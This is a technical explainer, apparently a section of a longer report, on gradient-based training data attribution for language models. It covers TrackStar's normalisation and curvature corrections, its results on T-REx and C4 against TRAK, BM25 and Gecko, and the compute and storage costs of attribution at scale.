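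When V is available, it mainly reflects the end of training. With β₂ at 0.999, most of the average comes from roughly the last thousand steps, about 0.5% of a 187,000-step run. Adafactor usually averages over a longer period as training continues, but it still gives recent steps more weight.

Recent values of V suit the curvature argument, which concerns the loss around the final parameters, and the tail-patch score, which measures the effect of one more training step from the finished model. They are less suitable for estimating a passage's effect when the model first trained on it, since the optimizer may have rescaled its gradient quite differently then. The ranking would stay the same if every entry of V had changed by the same factor, but there is little reason to expect that across billions of parameters.

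LESS reduces this problem by using the moments saved at each of its four checkpoints. With only one checkpoint, its average benchmark score fell from 49.3 to 47.8, but this also removed the gradients from the other three, so the moments may explain only part of the difference. To do the same for pretraining, developers would have to save the optimizer state throughout the run and compute gradients for the whole corpus at every checkpoint they used.

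## Task-specific curvature and unit normalisation

Dividing a gradient by √V rescales each parameter separately, so it doesn't account for any tendency of parameters to change together. A long passage also still has a larger gradient than a short one. TrackStar addresses both problems after projection by applying a curvature matrix fitted partly to the queries, then scaling every gradient to length one.

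### The complete formula

Chang and colleagues process training passages and queries in the same way. For any text z, they compute

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z)/√V)

and the influence of a training passage z on a query q is

score(z, q) = G(z) · G(q) / (‖G(z)‖ ‖G(q)‖)

The calculation has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, summed over tokens. All the tokens of a training passage count, but only the completion's tokens count for a query.
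2. Divide each entry by √V, using the optimizer's second-moment estimate V.
3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with the random projection P.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the curvature matrix R.
5. Divide by the length of the resulting vector.

The score is a cosine similarity, so it lies between −1 and 1. Earlier methods had used each of these steps in some form, but Chang and colleagues added a new way of building R.

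### Curvature after projection

The simplest version of R averages the outer product of each projected training gradient with itself over the training data, as TRAK does. With 65,536 numbers per gradient, the full matrix would have 4.3 billion entries. TrackStar keeps only the 268 million entries that fall within the 16 blocks of 4,096 numbers its projection produces. These blocks need a sixteenth of the full matrix's storage and about 1/256 of the operations to invert.

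Because each block spans four consecutive layers, R can capture correlations between neighbouring layers, which EK-FAC ignores. But each block has only 4,096 numbers to describe about 500 million parameters, so R describes curvature within a layer much more coarsely than EK-FAC does.

R also uses the tokens that appear in the text, whereas EK-FAC draws them from the model's predictions. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the resulting matrix, the empirical Fisher, only loosely follows the Hessian. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to one of two possible next tokens. The squared gradient with respect to that token's raw output score is 0.01 if the token appears and 0.81 if the other one does. Drawing tokens from the model gives an average of 0.09. Real text gives the same average only if the unlikely token appears 10% of the time. If the likely token always appears, the average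 is 0.01, and R understates the curvature by a factor of nine.

The influence formula requires R⁻¹ between the two gradients. Taking the square root lets TrackStar apply half of the correction to each side:

g_qᵀ R⁻¹ g_z = (R^(−1/2) g_q) · (R^(−1/2) g_z)

where g_q and g_z are the projected gradients. For a plain dot product, this split changes nothing. It does affect the normalised score, because TrackStar measures each vector's length after the curvature correction.

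### Suppressing the prompt template

Chang and colleagues wrote their factual queries from templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", with the answer "USA". When they estimated R from training passages alone, the same passages ranked highly for many queries, mostly passages with phrasing similar to the template. This may have happened because such phrasing is rare in web text. Its gradient directions would then have small values in R, and the inverse of R would do little to suppress them.

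They therefore mixed in a second matrix, computed in the same way from the gradients of the queries:

R = λ R_query + (1 − λ) R_train

Here λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, not the damping constant of earlier formulas. Directions that are strong in most queries have large values in R_query, so R^(−1/2) shrinks them.

For example, suppose there are two directions, one for the template and one for the individual fact. R_train is 1 in both, while R_query is 111 for the template and 1 for the fact. With λ = 0.9, the mixed values are 100 and 1, so R^(−1/2) divides the template component by 10 and leaves the fact component unchanged. The table compares two passages for a query with gradient (10, 2).

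| Passage | Gradient | Cosine with R_train alone | Cosine with mixed R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the template | (5, 0) | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Concerns the fact | (1, 2) | 0.61 | 0.92 |

Using R_query alone would greatly magnify directions that are rare among the queries, because their values would be close to zero before inversion. R_query also has no inverse if there are fewer queries than the 4,096 dimensions in each block, though Chang and colleagues had enough, with 5,415. In the mixture, R_train acts as damping. It adds more in directions where ordinary text has more curvature, whereas EK-FAC adds the same constant in every direction.

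### Choosing the mixing weight

Chang and colleagues chose λ so that R_query would dominate in roughly the 1,000 strongest task-specific directions, about 1.5% of the total. They sorted the singular values of each matrix from largest to smallest. For these matrices, the singular values are the curvatures along the matrix's main directions. They then set λ so that the two sorted curves, one for λR_query and one for (1 − λ)R_train, crossed at about the 1,000th value.

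If the 1,000th values are s_query and s_train, the curves cross when

λ s_query = (1 − λ) s_train, and so λ = s_train / (s_query + s_train)

For the T-REx experiment described below, λ was 0.90, which corresponds to s_train being nine times s_query. For C4, λ was 0.99, making s_train 99 times s_query. C4 passages are longer than T-REx sentences, so their summed gradients and the values in R_train are larger, and R_query needs more weight to have the same effect.

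The crossing point gives only a rough count of the directions the mixture suppresses, because the 1,000th direction of one matrix is generally not the 1,000th direction of the other. Chang and colleagues report that their two values worked well among the four they considered, 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999. These correspond to ratios of 1, 9, 99 and 999, so the search was accurate only to about a factor of ten.

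The figure of 1,000 has no derivation either. Sindlinger and colleagues reused it for their own queries, which came in pairs of one positive and one negative sentence. Chang and colleagues left the best number for a given task to future work. For commonsense questions, arithmetic and story writing, they used R_train alone because they considered the number of directions to suppress partly subjective and task-dependent.

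Deciding which similarities between a passage and a query are irrelevant is subjective. A researcher tracing individual facts wants to ignore the template, but one asking why the model answers in a certain format wants to keep it. Any set of texts can define what to suppress, not just the evaluation queries. Quirke and colleagues released the first open-source version of TrackStar in the library *Bergson*. One of *Bergson*'s example configurations averages the gradients of a set of biosecurity questions and mixes a matrix from those questions into R. The questions share a subject as well as a format, so the mixture may suppress some of the biology that the researcher is trying to trace.

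### Why long texts dominate without normalisation

TrackStar adds up gradients over tokens, so longer passages usually have longer gradients. If the token gradients are orthogonal and each has length one, the gradient of a 20-token sentence has length 4.5 and that of a 2,000-token passage has length 45. If the sentence's cosine similarity to a query is 0.20 and the passage's is 0.03, their dot products with a query gradient of length one are 0.89 and 1.34, so the passage ranks higher despite being much less similar. Without unit normalisation, Chang and colleagues often retrieved long, irrelevant passages from C4.

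Averaging over tokens instead of summing creates the opposite problem. Xia and colleagues averaged in LESS and found that shorter completions had larger gradients. Selecting data by dot product then strongly favoured short examples and gave markedly worse results, so they switched to cosine similarity. For a fixed R, dividing by the vector's norm gives the same score whether one sums or averages, because the two gradients differ only by a constant factor.

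Long or short text can affect gradient size, and unusual or mislabelled examples also tend to have large gradients. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) found that influence functions and gradient dot products selected training examples with extremely large norms as relevant, and that cosine similarity did better on several tests. Akyürek and colleagues normalised the gradients at each checkpoint in their version of TracIn for the same reason.

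Normalising the training gradients affects which passages rank first for a query, but normalising the query gradient does not, because it divides every score for that query by the same number.

Cosine similarity also does not remove every effect of length. If a passage repeats one sentence a hundred times, its gradient may point in nearly the same direction as that of a single copy, so normalisation barely penalises the repetition. For the incorrect prediction that "Présent" is in English, one of TrackStar's top three passages repeated the message "this entry is only available in English and All Languages". Normalisation can rank very short sentences too high.

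### Influence under a limit on overall change

Normalisation can be interpreted in terms of influence. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observed that influence functions often returned the same few outliers for many different queries. They proposed looking for the training example that could change the query's loss most while changing the model's losses overall by no more than a fixed amount.

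Let F be the Fisher information matrix, the average of g gᵀ when labels are drawn from the model's predictions. Changing the weight of example z by ε changes the loss on any other example x by about −ε g_xᵀF⁻¹g_z. The average squared change is therefore

ε² g_zᵀ F⁻¹ (average of g_x g_xᵀ) F⁻¹ g_z = ε² g_zᵀ F⁻¹ g_z

because the average in brackets is F itself. If this may not exceed δ², the largest allowed ε is δ/√(g_zᵀF⁻¹g_z). The largest change in the query's loss is then

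δ |g_qᵀ F⁻¹ g_z| / √(g_zᵀ F⁻¹ g_z)

The denominator is the length of F^(−1/2)g_z. Dividing by the length of the query's vector as well does not change the ranking, and gives the absolute value of a cosine similarity. TrackStar computes the same cosine similarity with R in place of F.

Suppose passage A has an influence of 2 on the query and 100 on itself, while passage B has an influence of 1 on the query and 4 on itself. The ordinary influence score ranks A first. If we divide each score by the square root of the passage's self-influence, A scores 2/10 = 0.2 and B scores 1/2 = 0.5, so B ranks first because it affects the query more relative to its overall effect on the model.

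Mixing R_query into the matrix makes the limit apply to a blend of the task's queries and ordinary training text. A passage that affects all the factual queries then scores lower than one that affects only the query in question. The derivation fits this case less exactly, because how far the parameters move depends on the curvature of the training loss, not on the queries.

Barshan and colleagues tested how much the limit changes the results by finding the most influential training image for each of 10,000 test images in a small image classifier. The ordinary influence function returned only 2,279 different images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.43. The relative score returned 8,336 different images, with an average probability of 0.93. They also examined why a model that classifies surnames by language labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. The ordinary influence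 function returned Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, while the relative score returned Russian names ending in "kov".

For each of 100 test images, they also retrained a simple digit classifier without the training image that each method ranked as most helpful. Removing the image ranked highest by the ordinary influence function raised the test image's loss by 0.0106 on average (standard error 0.0023), compared with 0.0086 (standard error 0.0028) for the relative score, so the difference may be due to chance. The overall change in the training losses was 0.879 for the ordinary influence function and 0.068 for the relative score. The relative score therefore found images that affected the test image about as much but had much less effect on the training losses overall.

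A normalised score no longer estimates the effect of deleting a passage. Two passages whose gradients point in the same direction have the same score, even if removing one would change the query's loss ten times as much as removing the other. This may not matter for finding specific, readable explanations, but it is a disadvantage for predicting the result of retraining.

### The T-REx test

T-REx is a collection of facts and Wikipedia sentences, with automatic annotations that link the two. Each fact consists of two entities and a relation, such as (Carleton College, country, USA). After removing ambiguous cases, Chang and colleagues had 1.2 million facts covering 97 relations. They wrote a template for each relation and searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. On average, 2.5 of these sentences stated a given fact.

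The queries were 5,415 facts, balanced by how many C4 passages mentioned both entities in the fact. Five frequency ranges, from 1–10 passages to 10,000–100,000, had 1,000 facts each, and the highest range, up to a million passages, had 415. Each query paired a prompt with the correct answer, even if the model would have answered differently. The 8-billion-parameter model got about 29% of these queries wrong.

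Chang and colleagues pretrained this model on C4, not on the T-REx sentences, although some of the same text may appear in both. The test therefore measures which sentences would affect the finished model, not which ones taught it the fact. They searched C4 separately to find influential passages in the actual training data.

The labels are also imperfect. When an abstract was annotated with a fact, Chang and colleagues counted any sentence in it that named each of the fact's entities as stating the fact. This rule recovered many sentences that the annotations had missed, but they acknowledge that it slightly favours word matching.

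### What each correction adds

The table gives the results for TRAK, TrackStar and five simpler versions of TrackStar.

| Version | Optimizer correction | Curvature matrix | Unit normalisation | MRR | Recall at 10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | no | training only | no | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Gradient dot product | no | none | no | 0.064 | 0.114 | +0.35% |
| Gradient cosine | no | none | yes | 0.266 | 0.358 | +0.65% |
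| Cosine with curvature | no | training only | yes | 0.290 | 0.399 | +0.85% |
| Cosine with optimizer correction | yes | none | yes | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71% |
| Cosine with both | yes | training only | yes | 0.295 | 0.406 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar | yes | mixed | yes | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |

Chang and colleagues match several of these versions to earlier methods. The dot product is close to TracIn with a single checkpoint, and the cosine with curvature corresponds to LoGra. The cosine with optimizer correction is close to LESS and to Akyürek and colleagues' version of TracIn.

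Normalisation made the largest difference, raising mean reciprocal rank (MRR) from 0.064 to 0.266 and nearly doubling the tail-patch score. Even T-REx sentences, which are much more uniform in length than web passages, evidently have gradients of very different sizes.

Either the optimizer correction or the unmixed curvature matrix alone raises MRR to about 0.30, and using both doesn't raise it further. This makes sense because both rescale gradients by their typical size. With 5,415 queries, the sampling error of each MRR is probably about 0.005, so the order of these three versions means little.

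The curvature matrix's advantage is clearer in the tail-patch scores. It raised the score from 0.65% to 0.85%, while the optimizer correction raised it only to 0.71%. Using both raised it to 0.87%. The matrix also accounts for correlations between directions, which seem to matter more for influence than rescaling each parameter separately. This result is encouraging for researchers who have a model's weights but not its optimizer state. But the table does not include the mixed matrix without the optimizer correction, so it does not show how much worse TrackStar itself would perform without that correction.

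The mixed matrix had the opposite pattern. It raised MRR from 0.295 to 0.365 and recall at 10 from 0.406 to 0.496, but it raised the tail-patch score only from 0.87% to 0.90%. Suppressing the template mainly helped TrackStar find sentences that state the fact, and had little effect on how much the retrieved sentences influenced the model.

Chang and colleagues were surprised that these corrections improved the tail-patch score. Normalisation and the mixed matrix both lower the rank of sentences with broad effects, but such sentences could still greatly raise the probability of the correct answer, and the tail-patch score does not penalise side effects. Chang and colleagues conclude that the corrections remove noise from the attribution scores. This is persuasive for normalisation, where the gain was 0.30 percentage points, but the gain from the mixed matrix is small enough that it might be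 chance.

The design of the tail-patch test may also explain part of the gain from normalisation. Adafactor, as originally published, limits the size of each update. If this limit applied to most of the test steps, training on sentences with very different gradient lengths would have moved the parameters by similar distances. The direction of a gradient would then predict the result better than its length would.

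The versions ranked in almost the same order for facts the model got right and facts it got wrong. TrackStar's MRR was similar for correct and incorrect facts (0.358 and 0.379), but its tail-patch score was lower for correct facts (0.69%, compared with 1.42%), probably because of saturation.

TrackStar's results depended somewhat on the wording of the prompts. Its MRR was 0.331 with shorter templates such as "was born in" and 0.299 with templates that moved the entity away from the start, such as "The birthplace of". Chang and colleagues compared the individual corrections only with the original templates, so the benefit of the mixed matrix may differ with other wordings.

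### Why TRAK collapsed

*TRAK* reports an MRR of 0.42 on an earlier fact-tracing benchmark, using a fine-tuned model with 300 million parameters. Chang and colleagues got a similar 0.401 when they reproduced that setting, with 300 distractors per query, but only 0.001 on the full set of sentences.

The larger pool explains part of the fall. A correct sentence that scores higher than 99.9% of the wrong ones will usually come first among 300 distractors, with an average of 0.3 wrong sentences above it, but in the full search about 19,600 will rank above it. Pool size cannot explain the whole fall, because TrackStar had an MRR of 0.365 on the same full pool.

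Most of the remaining difference comes from how TRAK weights tokens. The factor 1 − p, which turns margin gradients back into loss gradients, gives little weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently. Each token needs its own factor, but TRAK applies a single factor, 1 − p̄, to the whole passage, where p̄ is the average probability of the passage's tokens.

If the model gives the two tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5 and 0.999, their correct factors are 0.5 and 0.001, so the uncertain token should have 500 times the weight of the predictable one. TRAK gives both a factor of about 0.25. With equal factors, the many predictable tokens in ordinary text, such as the end of a common phrase, can together outweigh the few that carry the information.

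When Chang and colleagues applied the factor to each token, MRR rose from 0.001 to 0.122 and recall at 10 from 0.001 to 0.194. The earlier scores were low because the weights for individual tokens had been left out. The single factor for each passage had little effect on the results, since it ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0 across sentences.

With the correct weights, the margin can work nearly as well as the ordinary loss, giving an MRR of 0.293 against 0.295 in a version with normalisation, optimizer correction and unmixed curvature. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the margin as a choice of loss within TRAK rather than as a separate attribution method, and describes the factor 1 − p̄ as an approximate correction.

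The lack of normalisation probably explains much of the remaining gap. Even with correct token weights, TRAK scored 0.122, less than half the 0.266 that plain gradients reached with normalisation and no curvature matrix. In image classification, by contrast, curvature was the most important part of the method. *TRAK* reports that removing the curvature matrix lowered the linear datamodeling score from 0.499 to 0.056 on a two-class image dataset, while removing the factor 1 − p lowered it to 0.391. An image classifier makes one prediction per example, so one factor per example is correct. The images also have a fixed size, so differences in length cannot inflate their gradients.

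TRAK's earlier success with language models fits this explanation. The model in that study filled in a masked name, which is usually only a few tokens long, so averaging the token probabilities loses much less information than averaging over a whole sentence. TRAK selected the 500 most important training examples for each of 50 facts. Fine-tuning without them lowered accuracy on those facts by 34%, while removing the examples labelled as stating the facts lowered it by 12%.

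## Searching 160 billion tokens for influential examples

Chang and colleagues searched C4, on which the 8-billion-parameter model had trained for two epochs (complete passes through the data), with the same 5,415 factual queries. They scored all 365 million passages for each query, whereas earlier searches with models of about this size or larger covered only a sample of the corpus or a subset chosen by word matching.

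### How TrackStar compares with text search

C4 has no labels showing which passages state which facts, so Chang and colleagues used an entailment model to check whether a passage supported a given fact. This separate language model has 11 billion parameters and was fine-tuned to estimate whether one text implies another. They applied it to three sentences of a passage at a time and counted the passage as entailing the fact if any group of three scored at least 0.5.

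To measure the judge's errors, they labelled 100 passages it had marked as entailing and 100 it had marked as non-entailing, without knowing which were which. The false positive rate was 13% and the false negative rate was 11%. Just over half the errors involved passages that suggested the fact without strictly entailing it.

The table compares TrackStar with two simpler gradient methods and with two text search methods, BM25 and Gecko, which don't use the 8-billion-parameter model. Gradient cosine is TrackStar without the curvature matrix, and gradient dot product also leaves out unit normalisation. Gecko is a text embedding model, which converts each text into 768 numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

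| Method | Tail-patch score | MRR | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +2.11% | 0.338 | 0.515 |
| Gradient cosine | +1.95% | 0.252 | 0.393 |
| BM25 | +0.83% | 0.687 | 0.845 |
| Gecko | +0.54% | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| Gradient dot product | +0.04% | 0.003 | 0.015 |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer about 2.5 times as much as training on BM25's. TrackStar's top ten still included a passage stating the fact for just over half of the queries, a good result for a search over 365 million passages.

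TrackStar's recall may be higher than the table shows. If 11% of the passages that the judge rejects actually state the fact, and the errors are independent, a list of ten rejected passages has a 69% chance of containing at least one that states it. The judge rejected the whole list for 48.5% of TrackStar's queries and 15.5% of BM25's. The errors probably cluster on certain facts, which would make the effect smaller. They are also unlikely to explain why BM25's MRR is twice as high.

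T-REx marks which sentences state each fact, so comparisons on it don't depend on the judge. Training on those sentences raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.52 percentage points, while training on TrackStar's proponents raised it by 0.90. Of the three search methods, Gecko had the highest MRR on T-REx (0.620) but the lowest tail-patch score (+0.31%).

The gap was just as wide when Chang and colleagues used only one sentence per query instead of ten. The increase was 1.90 points for TrackStar, 0.94 for Gecko, 0.89 for the entailing sentences and 0.81 for BM25. The one-sentence test matters because T-REx has only 2.5 entailing sentences per fact on average, so most of BM25's top ten cannot state the fact, however well it searches. With two other sets of prompt templates, TrackStar's proponents also had about twice the effect of the entailing sentences.

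Chang and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that the text that states a fact may differ from the text that most influences a model to express it. It is also possible that TrackStar misses the passages that taught the model the fact, and that the tail-patch score cannot detect this. Deciding between these explanations requires examining what the tail-patch score measures.

### What a tail-patch step can show

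*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes the tail-patch score as a measure of the "direct, causal impact" of influential examples. This is accurate for one kind of impact, the effect of training the finished model a little more. For a small step, that effect depends on the dot product of the query gradient and the passage's optimizer-corrected gradient. TrackStar's score is a compressed and rescaled version of the same dot product, so the test measures something very close to what a gradient score predicts. BM25 and Gecko don't use these gradients to score passages.

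Gradient-based methods can still fail the tail-patch test. On C4, the gradient dot product scored much lower than BM25, and on T-REx, training on TRAK's proponents slightly lowered the probability of the correct answer. TrackStar's high scores are therefore good evidence that its corrections and compression preserve useful gradient information.

The increase in an answer's probability after training on a passage again doesn't show what would have happened if the passages had been missing from pretraining. Suppose 500 passages state a fact and the trained model gives the answer a probability of 0.95. Training on one of them again can raise the probability by at most 0.05, even if removing all 500 before pretraining would have left it near zero.

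A passage that does not state the fact can have a larger effect than one that does. If the model predicts the answer with a probability of 0.95 in a passage that states the fact, the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's raw output score has a size of 0.05. If the same word has a probability of only 0.10 in a passage that does not state the fact, the gradient has a size of 0.90. Even if only a fifth of the larger gradient carries over to the query, while all of the smaller one does, the passage that does not state the fact has more than three times the effect.

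The choice of queries makes this problem worse because the sample contains many facts that the model had already learned. The model answered about 71% of the 5,415 queries correctly, compared with 32.4% of the prompts in the full fact dataset. The difference arose partly because Chang and colleagues limited the number of facts in the sample that all their models got wrong.

The T-REx results for known and unknown facts partly support this interpretation. Training on an entailing sentence raised the answer's probability by 0.32 points for facts the model got right and by 1.10 points for facts it got wrong. The effect was thus more than three times as large for the facts it got wrong, while the effect of TrackStar's proponents was only twice as large. But TrackStar's proponents still had the larger effect in both groups, so saturation probably does not explain the whole difference.

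A tail-patch step also differs from a pretraining step in timing and batch size. The model had already trained on every C4 passage twice, so the C4 scores measure the effect of a third exposure. The step uses a single passage, while pretraining used batches of 1,024 sequences. Taking the same steps from early checkpoints, before the model had learned the facts, would give better evidence about which passages taught them.

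Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the tail-patch score is useful beyond the final step. They tested many versions of several attribution methods on GPT-2 and found that tail-patch scores increased almost linearly with the linear datamodeling score, which requires retraining. The method furthest from the line ranked examples by the similarity of the model's internal representations, without using gradients. These results support using the tail-patch score to compare gradient methods with each other. They give less support for using it to compare TrackStar with BM25 or Gecko, which don't use gradients.

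TrackStar does not always do best on this kind of test either. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text and had it generate 25 sentences. For each sentence, they took one training step on each method's top ten training examples together and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. The average change, as a share of the original probability, was 57.0% for BM25, 29.9% for Gecko, 8.9% for TrackStar and 8.8% for random examples.

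This reverses the earlier result, but the two tests differ in several ways. Berdoz and colleagues counted increases and decreases in probability alike and left the query-based part out of TrackStar's curvature matrix. Their queries were whole generated sentences, which give BM25 many more words to match than a short factual prompt. TrackStar scored almost the same as random examples, so their version may have worked badly on such a small model.

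### Evidence that gradient methods miss the source of a fact

Nobody knows which passages in C4 taught the model a given fact, so a search of C4 cannot show directly whether TrackStar missed them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports an experiment in which the source is known. It used versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on invented facts, such as functions that always return the same value. The model could only have learned these facts from the fine-tuning documents. The queries used wording that did not appear in any document stating the facts.

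BM25 found the source documents reliably because they contained distinctive words, such as the functions' names. The gradient methods did much worse. In the function task, TrackStar found less than 35% of the source documents, whether each fact appeared in one document or fifty. In a second task, where the model learned rules for sorting objects, no gradient method found more than 32%.

The main cause seems to be the saturation described above. The loss gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives a token. Once the model has learned a fact, this factor is small for the words that state it, so the gradients of the document's other words can outweigh theirs. Unit normalisation does not help, because it rescales the whole document's gradient and leaves each word's share unchanged.

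In one case, a document that stated the queried rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Removing the factor 1 − p moved it to 12th. Removing the factor and scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens raised TrackStar's recall by 35 percentage points on average.

These changes may not work as well on C4. TRAK collapsed on the T-REx sentences largely because it did not apply this factor to each token, so removing the factor clearly hurt there. A plausible reason for the difference is that the words a model predicts confidently in web text mostly complete common phrases, while in the fine-tuning documents they include facts the model has just learned. The experiment is good evidence that gradient methods can miss the only source of a fact, but it does not show how often this happens in pretraining.

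BM25's lead also depends on how the test is built. In T-REx and C4, a passage that states a fact usually contains the same names as the query, which favors word matching. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, reduced this overlap by replacing names in the supporting text with related but incorrect ones, such as Google for Microsoft. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, recall at 50 was then 0.313 for BM25, 0.626 for gradient cosine and 0.625 for a comparison of internal representations. BM25 did better than the gradient methods on earlier benchmarks, which did not replace names.

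Both explanations for the C4 results are probably partly right. Text that does not state a fact can affect a finished model's answer, and gradient methods can miss text that taught the model the fact. Measuring how much each contributes would require removing candidate passages from C4 and pretraining the model again.

### What the retrieved passages contain

Chang and colleagues published the top passage for ten randomly sampled queries, and only one of these passages clearly states the fact. This is roughly consistent with the overall results, since an MRR of 0.338 means the top passage entailed the fact for at most about a third of queries. The table shows six of the ten queries, plus one about Cadillac that the researchers chose as an example of noise.

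| Query and answer | Top passage | Apparent connection |
|---|---|---|
| Cast member of *Happily Divorced*: Fran Drescher | News of the wedding of the show's star, Fran Drescher | States the fact |
| Occupation of Michel Sardou: actor | The lighting on Sardou's concert tour | Same person, different subject |
| Language of Lars Johansson: Swedish | Family record of Lars Johan Larsson | Similar name |
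| Birthplace of Jean-Baptiste Forest: Paris | Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec's animations of a Kubrick film | Same first name |
| Person Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney | Gerlaw City, named after Robert Gerlaw | Same relation |
| Genre of *Stadium Beyond the Stars*: science fiction | A blog series on science fiction called *Beyond the Stars* | Part of the title, and the answer |
| City where Cadillac was formed: Detroit | A podcast about comics | None |

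Partial matches like these are common. For facts with 100 to 1,000 mentions in C4, nearly 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% contained at least part of one of the two names in it. Across all queries, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages make the answer more likely in general, much as frequent mentions of English could make it the default answer to any question about language.

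Partial matches were more common for rare facts, where the model may have to guess from a name. For the earlier query about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the second passage, like the first, was about a different Alemayehu. It was a comment on an Alemayehu Eshete song with Addis Ababa in its title. This connects the first name with the city, which would be enough for a guess. Other passages support a chain of reasoning, as in the earlier case of the Dutch speaker born in Amsterdam.

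These explanations are plausible, but word matching cannot show that a passage affected the model in the way suggested. Calculating separate tail-patch scores for entailing passages, partial matches and unrelated passages would help test them. The Disneyland example may also be a side effect of the method. The mixed curvature matrix suppresses what many queries share, but "is named after" belongs to only one of 97 relations, so its wording may have been too rare to suppress.

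The share of passages that stated the fact or contained its names fell for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 mentions. For example, the top passage for the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin listed a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to saturation, because a model learns such facts early in training. Errors in the dataset are another cause. In one query, the question is which country "City" is in, and the answer marked correct is Finland. This counts as a very common fact because "city" is a common word.

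Repetitive passages, such as the language notice described earlier, can also rank above passages that state the fact. Suppose a sentence with a cosine similarity of 0.40 to the query appears in a passage with 19 unrelated sentences. If all 20 sentences have orthogonal gradients of equal length, and the other 19 have no similarity to the query, the passage's similarity is 0.40/√20, or about 0.09. A passage that repeats one sentence with a similarity of 0.10 keeps a similarity of about 0.10 and ranks higher. Long passages with one relevant sentence are therefore at a disadvantage, even after normalisation.

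Chang and colleagues also searched for passages that influenced answers to arithmetic word problems. The passages ranked most influential for the correct answers generally contained mathematical operations and similar problems, but the model solved only 1.6% of the problems. Passages can therefore look relevant even when the model has not learned to produce the answer.

### Tracing the model's wrong answers

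A developer might use attribution to find out why a model gave a wrong answer. Chang and colleagues took the 1,592 queries that the model got wrong and searched C4 for passages that influenced its incorrect answers. For 28.5% of these queries, the judge found at least one passage in the top ten that supported the model's answer.

Many of these answers were not really wrong. The dataset lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, but the model called him an actor, which is also true. It placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom instead of Australia, and both countries have a park with that name. Chang and colleagues removed clearly ambiguous questions and answers that did not fit the prompt, which left 966 wrong answers, about 39% fewer than before.

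Only 7.1% of the retrieved passages supported the incorrect answer, and a much larger share were partial matches. This suggests that the model usually guessed from names and common associations instead of repeating false statements in C4. But TrackStar found no entailing passage for nearly half of the correct answers, so it could have missed false statements too. BM25 would be better for checking whether C4 contains such statements.

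### The effect of model size and training

TrackStar's MRR on T-REx rose with the number of parameters and over the course of training. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which answered 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% of the factual prompts correctly. All three were trained on the same data in the same order, so differences in the data cannot explain the trend across model sizes. Chang and colleagues take both increases as evidence that models rely more on text that states individual facts as they get larger and are trained on more data.

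Alternatively, TrackStar may work better on larger models. If a larger model represents two people with similar names more distinctly, the gradients of sentences about them will be easier to tell apart. Entailing sentences would then rank higher even if the larger model had learned the facts in the same way as a smaller model. The T-REx sentences were not selected from the model's training data, so a rise in their ranking is only indirect evidence about how the model learned.

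Saturation should work against the trend, because better models have already learned more of the facts. MRR rose anyway, which makes the result more impressive. If the trend continues, people may find it easier to interpret the passages that gradient methods retrieve for newer models. However, the comparison covers only three model sizes and one corpus, and even in the largest model, TrackStar's proponents had more effect than the sentences that state the fact.

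## What an attribution run costs in compute, storage and query time

TrackStar's search of C4 scored 365 million passages for 5,415 queries. Attribution at this scale requires computing the training gradients, fitting the curvature, storing the compressed gradients and answering queries. The resources needed for these steps grow at different rates, and a method that reduces them for one step may not reduce them for the others.

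### The four costs for C4

The table gives a formula for each cost and its value for the 8-billion-parameter model. The values are calculated from the sizes that Chang and colleagues report, not measured.

| Cost | Formula | Value for C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient pass | 6 × parameters × tokens | 7.7 × 10²¹ operations |
| Curvature fit | 2 × passages × blocks × (numbers per block)² | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ operations |
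| Storage | passages × numbers per passage × bytes per number | 95.7 terabytes |
| Scoring one query | 2 × passages × numbers per passage | 4.8 × 10¹³ operations |

The 6 in the gradient formula is a standard estimate of the operations needed per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes about two and the backward pass about four, half to carry the gradient back to each layer's inputs and half to compute the gradient of its weights. Training requires the same operations, so a gradient pass over C4 takes as much computation as one epoch, about half of this model's two-epoch training run. On GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, the pass would take about 5,300 GPU-hours, or three and a half days on 64 GPUs.

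A published timing is roughly consistent with this. Li and colleagues needed 68 hours on one GPU to compute and store a 7-billion-parameter model's gradients for 2.2 million examples of up to 1,024 tokens each. At that rate, C4's 160 billion tokens would take at least 4,800 GPU-hours.

Storing 65,536 four-byte numbers for each of 365 million passages takes 95.7 trillion bytes. This matches the 87 terabytes that Chang and colleagues report, if a terabyte means 2⁴⁰ bytes. At about four bytes of text per token, the index is roughly 150 times as large as the corpus. Two-byte numbers would halve the index's size, but according to Quirke and colleagues, nobody has established how much reducing gradient precision affects accuracy.

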